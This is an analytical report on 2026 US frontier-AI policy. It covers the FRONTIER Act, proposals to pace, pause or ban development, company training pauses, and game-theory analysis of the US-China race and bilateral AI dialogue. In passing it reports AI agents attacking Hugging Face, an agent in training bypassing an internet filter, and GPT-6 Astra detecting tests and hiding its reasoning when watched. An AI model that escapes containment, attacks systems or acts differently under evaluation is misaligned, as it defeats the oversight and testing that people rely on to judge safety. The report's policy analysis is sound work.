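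The sponsors of these bills also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock argued that the earlier draft restricted state laws so broadly that it was worse than no federal law, though he thought its safety rules were the best yet proposed. Trahan has since moved towards a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, so the bill could lose its main Republican supporter.

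A federal law requiring developers to test and disclose before release will need Republican votes, because Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at no fewer than 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Some Republicans have sponsored these bills, but supporting a bill is much easier than voting against a president of one's own party. A modest law that Trump could present as an extension of his June order is more likely to pass than one creating an FDA-style agency.

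### Would the rules stifle innovation?

Opponents argue that complying with rules takes time, that the expense entrenches large companies, and that the public loses the benefits of better AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the federal government's opposition to state rules to such concerns. Each argument is more convincing against some duties than others.

Disclosure takes staff time but need not delay a release, because a developer can publish its report on the day it launches the model. Government testing could add 30 to 60 days under Gottheimer's bill, or less if it overlaps with the company's own tests. A deadline for government testing keeps developers from waiting indefinitely, but it also lets some models be released unchecked. An approval agency without a deadline could cause much longer delays. Releases can also be delayed without a licensing law, as Anthropic found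 in June.

The common claim that large companies use regulation to crush small rivals is hard to believe for the FRONTIER Act, because its heavier duties would fall only on large developers. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the bill's threshold, would cost about $70 million at the price per operation that Erben and colleagues cite, so most start-ups will never be covered. The safety plan and annual audit would apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed verification would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These tiers may even be too lenient, since a company with billions from investors but no revenue would escape the heavier duties.

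Requiring approval before release is harder on newcomers than on large companies. A large company can sell its older models while it waits, but a newcomer with one model has nothing to sell. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million, which is harsh for a small developer, although the Commission can impose less. Companies of any size have reason to complain about conflicting state laws, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many in the industry want a federal law to replace them. That complaint supports a single set of rules, whether strict or lenient.

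The public loses more from testing delays if they accumulate. Suppose testing adds a month to every release. If the developer trains its next model during each test, the public gets every model a month late, including the tenth. If the developer has to stop training during each test, the tenth model arrives ten months late. Most proposals for testing before release would let training continue.

Even a month's delay can matter, because withholding a model that can find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, may leave hospitals or banks exposed for longer. A testing scheme can reduce this risk by giving trusted defenders early access. A developer might also keep a model out of a strictly regulated market altogether, and that market could then go without it for much longer than the test would take. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions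 were available in the EU.

Guardrails can slow innovation, because a test strict enough to stop a dangerous model will sometimes hold up a harmless one. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, therefore oversimplified when she said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". Disclosure and incident reports, though, would probably cause little delay, and they would give regulators information that they now get from newspapers. The case for mandatory approval is less certain because nobody has yet run such a system for frontier models. European enforcement is only a few months old, but comparing release dates in Europe and the United States over the next year or two would give a better estimate of the delay than either side has now.

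## Slowing, pausing and banning development

Testing and disclosure rules affect how companies build frontier models and when they may release them. Stricter proposals would slow companies' development of stronger models or stop it. News reports often use "slowdown", "pause" and "moratorium" interchangeably, but the proposals differ in what they would stop, for how long, and what would end the restriction.

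### Pacing, pauses and bans

Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development without necessarily stopping it. A pause temporarily stops a defined activity, such as training larger models, and sets a condition for resuming it. A ban is a prohibition with no fixed end, though lawmakers may later repeal it.

Slowing, pausing and banning development would have different effects on a developer that finishes a stronger model every four months. A pacing rule might make it wait eight months between models. A pause would stop it from training a stronger model until it met a condition, such as a set security standard. A ban on superintelligence would let it continue until its models approached the forbidden level, when it would have to stop permanently unless the law changed. Such a ban could therefore restrict the company less over the next year than a pause would.

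Any of these limits would let people keep the products they already use. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) points out that ChatGPT would still work if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications.

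"Pacing" has a wide and a narrow sense. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, so a pause would be the slowest possible pace. Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses the word for something milder that does not include halting training.

### What the main proposals would stop

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the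 statement easier to sign than a call to stop. The blogger Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and that OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown and proposed three steps:

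1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

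Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The second step is legally harder, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. A letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), published about a week before his essay, urged the companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which would raise the same legal problem.

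In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turns these ideas into principles for a law. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's framework would let regulators block a company's internal training as well as its releases if they judged the risk unacceptable. Blocking training would amount to a pause for that company. Amodei mainly objects to stopping every company at once without considering the precautions each has taken.

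Campaigners want everyone to stop. The Pause AI UK marcher wanted a moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely, but set no end date. In 2023, the signatories of a well-known open letter asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the longest pause, a worldwide "Halt" to developing and deploying frontier systems. It would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. MIRI proposes first building the legal and technical means of stopping, much as the employees proposed for slowing down.

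The best-known call for a ban is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. *AISN 65*, a newsletter edition from that autumn, counted over 50,000 signatories. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Although these conditions make the proposal resemble a pause, it is closer to a ban because it has no end date and the public might never agree. Companies could still improve models that fall short of superintelligence, but this would require a way to tell where that threshold lies.

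Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The post sets no threshold for "advanced" and no condition for ending the pause, so a bill would have to specify both.

Her post came on 22 November, the day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay that many readers took as support for such measures. Wang wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, "is arriving", and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system that improved itself without limits. According to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and wanted the industry to leave its "default path". He did not say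 whether Meta was on that path.

Wang did not ask for a pause, a ban or a law. His most specific point came the next day, when he noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had urged all companies to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers instead of self-improving AI (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)). Limiting the share of computing power used for self-improving AI would not necessarily slow its development. If a company quadrupled its computing power and cut that share from 50% to 20%, it would still have 60% more computing power for this work than before.

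| Proposal | What would stop or slow | What would end the limit | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; governments would prepare the tools | Not stated | Preparation for pacing |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | The rate of improvement; training continues if safeguards are adequate | Adequate safeguards for each model, confirmed by outsiders | Pacing, with a stop for companies that fail |
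| Pause AI UK marcher, November 2026 | Training of the largest systems | The ability to train them safely | Pause |
| MIRI's Halt, 2025 | Development and deployment of frontier systems worldwide | Justified confidence in safety, perhaps after decades | Long pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Ban |
| Ansari, November 2026 | Advanced development; superintelligence | Not stated | Pause and ban |
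| Wang, November 2026 | Nothing specified | Not stated | None; a call to change course |

### Setting a speed limit

Amodei's simplest pacing rule is a waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Safety research is exempt. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company.

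Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the proposed slowdown hopelessly small. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h instead of stopping. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level, so a 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days.

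The proposed law looks better by the same calculation. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. That total is an upper limit on the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

OpenAI has suggested measuring progress directly. In November it published figures on how the "perplexity" of its models had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and proposed using this as a pacing measure, as Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, and the text has n tokens, then

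perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A rule could cap how far a model's perplexity may fall in a year on an agreed set of texts. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. But the cap would miss much of what makes agents dangerous, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

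Pacing could also last much longer. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, dismisses the scenario as absurd, mainly because it forecasts that the economy will double every year for much of the 2030s while employment falls to 12%. Those numbers are hard to believe, but the case for a delay doesn't depend on them.

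### The argument for a pause

The usual case for a general pause has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards.
2. The resulting harm could be irreversible.
3. Extra time would improve the safeguards.
4. Governments or companies could make a pause hold.

Someone who accepts the first three and rejects the fourth may wish for a pause and still vote against one.

### Capabilities and safeguards

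There is fairly good evidence that development is speeding up. METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that it was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. They attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whom Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes, believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means making a model behave as people intend.)

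Safety tests are becoming less reliable. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

Opponents of a pause reply that better models also produce better safeguards, so a pause would delay both. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. This objection is strong where a person can easily check the result, as with a software patch, but weaker for alignment. If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, a more capable model may make the problem harder to detect, and researchers would hesitate to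 trust that model's help in solving it.

### Irreversible harm

After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Such damage would be disastrous but recoverable. The argument for a pause depends more on irreversible harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, for which the evidence is still mostly theoretical.

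AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected to the 2023 letter because it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse (The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). The incidents of 2026 have made the threats less hypothetical but have not shown that the worst outcomes are likely.

The more difficult objection is that delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A rough calculation shows how the two harms compare. Suppose, generously to the opponents of a pause, that one year's delay costs 20 million lives through later cures. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

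20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25%

or a quarter of a percentage point. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Anyone who accepts even a tenth of that figure should think a year's pause worthwhile if it would remove a quarter of the remaining risk. For a pause of 20 years at the same annual cost, the required reduction is 5 percentage points, which is far more demanding. The sum leaves out future generations, which favours a pause, and the possibility that a pause increases the danger, which counts against it.

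### What extra time would buy

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are extremely useful for safety research, and that an extra year or two would now be valuable.

His comparison can also be used against a pause today. In three years, researchers may think the models of 2026 were as uninformative as he thinks the models of 2023 were. If so, research during a long pause now would soon yield little. Supporters of a pause can answer that researchers have barely begun to study existing models. Researchers still have no reliable way to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well because it recognises a test, and they can work on that without a stronger model. This reply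 is convincing for a pause of about a year, but less so for one of decades.

A pause of fixed length helps only if people use the time well, and companies could spend it merely preparing their next training runs. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, avoids this by tying the pause to a particular danger. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the other developers, which pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the danger and met set safety thresholds. A scheme like this relies on the tests, so the difficulty with Astra would affect it too.

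In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi responds to Dario Amodei's three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. Zvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he would, the disagreement is about enforcement. If not, Zvi argues, Amodei needs to explain why he is confident that developers can build such systems safely, and Zvi finds no explanation in Amodei's essay.

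### Making a pause hold

A pause has to bind rivals who may not want to stop, and outsiders need a way to check that they have stopped. Even with both, companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, then train a far larger model as soon as it ended, a problem often called an overhang.

If companies' stocks of chips kept growing as fast as frontier training compute has, doubling about every six months, the largest possible training run after a pause of T months would be larger than the largest before it by a factor of

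2^(T ÷ 6)

That is 17% after six weeks, fourfold after a year and sixteenfold after two. A sixteenfold jump could skip several generations of models, along with the milder accidents that people learn from. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but it gave everyone a warning before anything worse happened.

However, the larger model would not arrive earlier than it would have without the pause, and society would still have had the extra time. Companies would also have less reason to buy as many chips while they could not use them for training, although they would still need chips to serve customers.

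Governments could also restart development in stages. If each new model could use at most twice the compute of the last, and testers had three months with each one, a sixteenfold increase would take four doublings and at least a year. With a staged restart, the risk of an overhang is a good reason to plan the end of a pause carefully but a weak argument against pausing at all. The risk is more serious if a pause collapses suddenly, because nobody would then enforce the stages.

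### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Several companies have stopped some of their work in 2026, which provides limited evidence on the last two premises. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run while it strengthened security. The Indian Express described that run as still on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted on 28 August.

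The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the open internet, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

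This second pause has almost certainly ended, at least in part. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by 19 November. Preparing them almost certainly required the kind of testing OpenAI had stopped, so that part of the pause lasted less than nine weeks. The release doesn't show when large-scale training resumed or which safeguards satisfied the company.

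Amodei says Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), who quotes the relevant passage in the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls this a pause. It fits the definition above, though Amodei prefers "delay". Amodei says that no incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. In the meantime, it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and setting up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

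Outsiders cannot fully verify that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new model. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it also provides the best supporting evidence, which is that Anthropic had already told investors, in stock market listing documents filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for "more than a month". False statements in such documents carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic still decides exactly how long it lasts and what counts as satisfactory progress.

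Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company's call in June for developers to slow down or pause came days after it had reportedly filed for a listing. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes it hard to say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

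Anthropic says the delay is expensive, and it has also held back the general release of some advanced models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks a year ago, so the delay sets the company back about twice as much as it would have then.

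These stops show that a frontier developer can interrupt valuable work for several weeks and survive. They are weak evidence that it could survive a year-long pause, when investors could lose patience and staff would have time to leave for competitors. Each company also chose what to stop and when to restart. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

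The companies did not pause at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the escape that led to OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 on the market in November, the month Anthropic had planned to start training its next model.

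## The race argument and the talks between the United States and China

OpenAI released new models while Anthropic was delaying its next one, and countries could treat each other the same way. If the United States held back its frontier developers and China did not, China might catch up or take the lead. President Trump has refused to slow American AI for this reason, so anyone who proposes a limit on frontier models has to answer the race argument:

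1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. A rival will not restrain itself.
3. Therefore, a country that restrains itself hands its rival the lead.

### Whether the leader wins outright

Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins," by which he meant AI in general, according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, makes a more modest claim. He wants American AI companies to stay ahead because they are "our shield" against foreign attacks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

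Bessent's claim is easier to believe than Trump's, because a company whose model finds software flaws a few months before an attacker's model does can fix them first. But better defences don't give a country the lasting power over its rivals that Trump's remark implies.

A lead would be decisive only if it lasted or grew. It might grow if AI systems designed their own successors, because a country that started a few months earlier could pull further ahead with each generation. METR's estimate that AI had helped Anthropic speed up its work is some evidence for this.

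On the other hand, AI abilities spread, partly because developers can distil a rival's model cheaply. In 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. If the accusation is right, American progress also speeds up China's. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent for any country hoping to keep a permanent lead. For four years only the United States had them, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

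A decisive advantage is possible but unproven. It is most plausible with self-improving AI, which would also be the hardest kind to control, so the first country to build it might not be able to control it.

### Whether China would hold back

Several Chinese experts have said that China should not slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace. The speakers were scientists and academics and were not announcing government policy, although the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, calls them "Chinese leaders".

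The same experts accept some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the self-improving AI that Amodei wants to slow. Gong wants mandatory incident reports and points to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. China already regulates recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and in May it confirmed it was speeding up work on a general AI law. This evidence suggests that China would reject a general slowdown but still impose some limits on itself.

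From China's point of view, the premise applies equally to the United States. After the September summit, Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each side can quote the other as evidence that any restraint would be one-sided. If both act on those quotations, neither will hold back, as the premise assumes.

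### How much of the lead restraint would cost

A country that limits its AI development loses its lead only if the limits last long enough for its rival to catch up. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", though he has every reason to exaggerate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agrees that the United States has an advantage but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

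If Trump's figure for the American lead is right, a six-week delay like Anthropic's, adopted by every American company, would use up about a tenth of it. A 30-day government test would use less, or almost nothing if training continued during the test. The waiting periods that Amodei wants Congress to require could add up to 12 to 18 months, which is the whole lead. The race argument is therefore a weak objection to testing and disclosure, but a strong one to a long pause that binds only American companies.

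Even that calculation assumes that China's rate of progress doesn't depend on what American companies do. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, slowing American companies would slow them too. People who warn both that China copies American AI and that it would overtake the United States during a pause need to explain how much of China's progress is independent of American work.

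### When continuing is always better

Game theory helps show where the race argument holds. Suppose each government must either restrain its frontier developers or let them continue, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
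| United States continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by holding back too. If China continues, the United States gets 2 by continuing and 1 by holding back. The United States does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true for China. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a government that believes these payoffs has reason to continue even if it is certain that its rival will stop.

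Two countries can escape the dilemma if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to restrain itself until the other breaks the deal. A country that breaks it earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. The promise is worth keeping if each country values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But if it is true that "whoever wins SI wins", one round of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, and there may be no later round in which to punish it.

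### When restraint can pay

Now change two of the outcomes. Restraining together is worth 4 to each country, and racing ahead alone is worth only 3.

| | China restrains | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States continues | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The best choice now depends on what the other country does. Let p be the probability that China restrains itself. On average, the United States gets

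restraining: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

continuing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as continuing when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ ½. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. The situation is stable if both countries restrain themselves, but also if both continue, because a country that expects its rival to continue does better by continuing too.

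The required probability of one half depends on the payoffs in the table. If restraining alone were worth −5 instead of 1, because the rival would dominate the world, the required probability would be seven in eight. A government that fears a decisive defeat therefore needs far more assurance than one that fears losing some exports.

### The beliefs that turn one game into the other

A government moves from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt when it thinks that winning the race is dangerous for the winner. To see how much danger this takes, go back to the prisoner's dilemma and suppose that, if either country continues, there is a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing ahead alone is then worth 4(1 − d), while restraining together is still worth 3. Racing ahead becomes the worse of the two when

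4(1 − d) < 3, or d > 25%

Restraint is then the better choice if the probability that the rival also restrains itself is at least (1 − d) ÷ 3d. At a danger of 40%, that is one half, as in the stag hunt above. At 25%, the lowest danger at which restraint can be the better choice, a government would need to be certain of its rival's restraint. If it counts the disaster as −10 instead of zero, this minimum falls to about 7%.

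Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction would be high enough on the second scale but not on the first, so two people who accept it can reasonably disagree about the race. To escape the prisoner's dilemma, a person would also have to believe that restraint would remove the danger and that the disaster would hit the leader too. Someone who thinks Chinese AI is the danger and American AI is the cure is still in the dilemma. Bessent expresses this view when he calls Chinese models "dangerous" and American labs the best defence. The attack on Hugging Face counts against his view, because the agents belonged to an American company.

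Both governments would need to see the danger, and each would need to know that the other sees it. Talks can help with this even if they produce no limits. But neither government can learn from talks alone whether the other is keeping a promise, which requires verification.

The tables treat each country as one player, although American companies also race each other. They also leave out the many choices governments have between stopping and carrying on, and the talks of 2026 were about some of the easiest of these.

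### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led by diplomats and security officials. China called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Later that year, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little else followed. When Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he named AI as one of several areas where the two countries could work together. According to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025), it was unclear how the White House had responded.

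When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this the following week, The Standard reports. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Both governments share that interest, and neither would have to slow its AI development to pursue it.

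### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first session of the AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry announced it the next day, according to National Business Daily's *商务部* (2026). The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, which the same two men lead. It therefore gets senior attention, but AI safety shares the agenda with trade issues such as tariffs and soybeans.

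Trump and Xi then endorsed the dialogue at their Washington summit and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's account, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's.

| | White House | Chinese government |
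|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence"; the White House says both leaders agreed to the term | "AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |

The two versions differ only in the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference has little practical effect as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if someone later read the term narrowly, as AI far beyond human ability, a channel for "super intelligence incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far.

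Neither government published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what information each side would have to give the other.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he wanted from the next round of talks. He expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as ChinaTechNews quotes him in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he still expected the competition to continue.

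Two days later, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), welcomed cooperation but accused the United States of contradicting itself by urging cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were.

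### Whether the November session took place

Analysts had expected a session on AI around the Shenzhen summit, but there is no public confirmation that one took place. According to The Free Press Journal, the South China Morning Post reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI there.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave a later date, reporting in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing for it partly online. But the article gives the agreed deadline as the end of the year, whereas China's commerce ministry had said before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on the article. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin,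 was still discussing what the next talks should cover. At the start of December, The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

The September session is the only one known to have taken place under the 2026 agreement. China announced it within a day, and both governments like to publicize progress, so the lack of an announcement about another session suggests that it was delayed. Officials may still have met quietly or by video.

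### What the dialogue covers

The two sides have agreed on a modest set of subjects, under which they may exchange views on risks and benefits, compare how they test models, and warn each other of incidents. Bessent has said later talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

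A warning channel is useful even between governments determined to race. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A quick call could stop a retaliation that neither side wanted. This holds whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a government that warns its rival about an accident gives up almost none of its lead.

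However, a government can use the channel to share only what it knows. If the July attack had hit a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Washington could not have told Beijing whether it was American or an accident until OpenAI came forward, five days after the disclosure.

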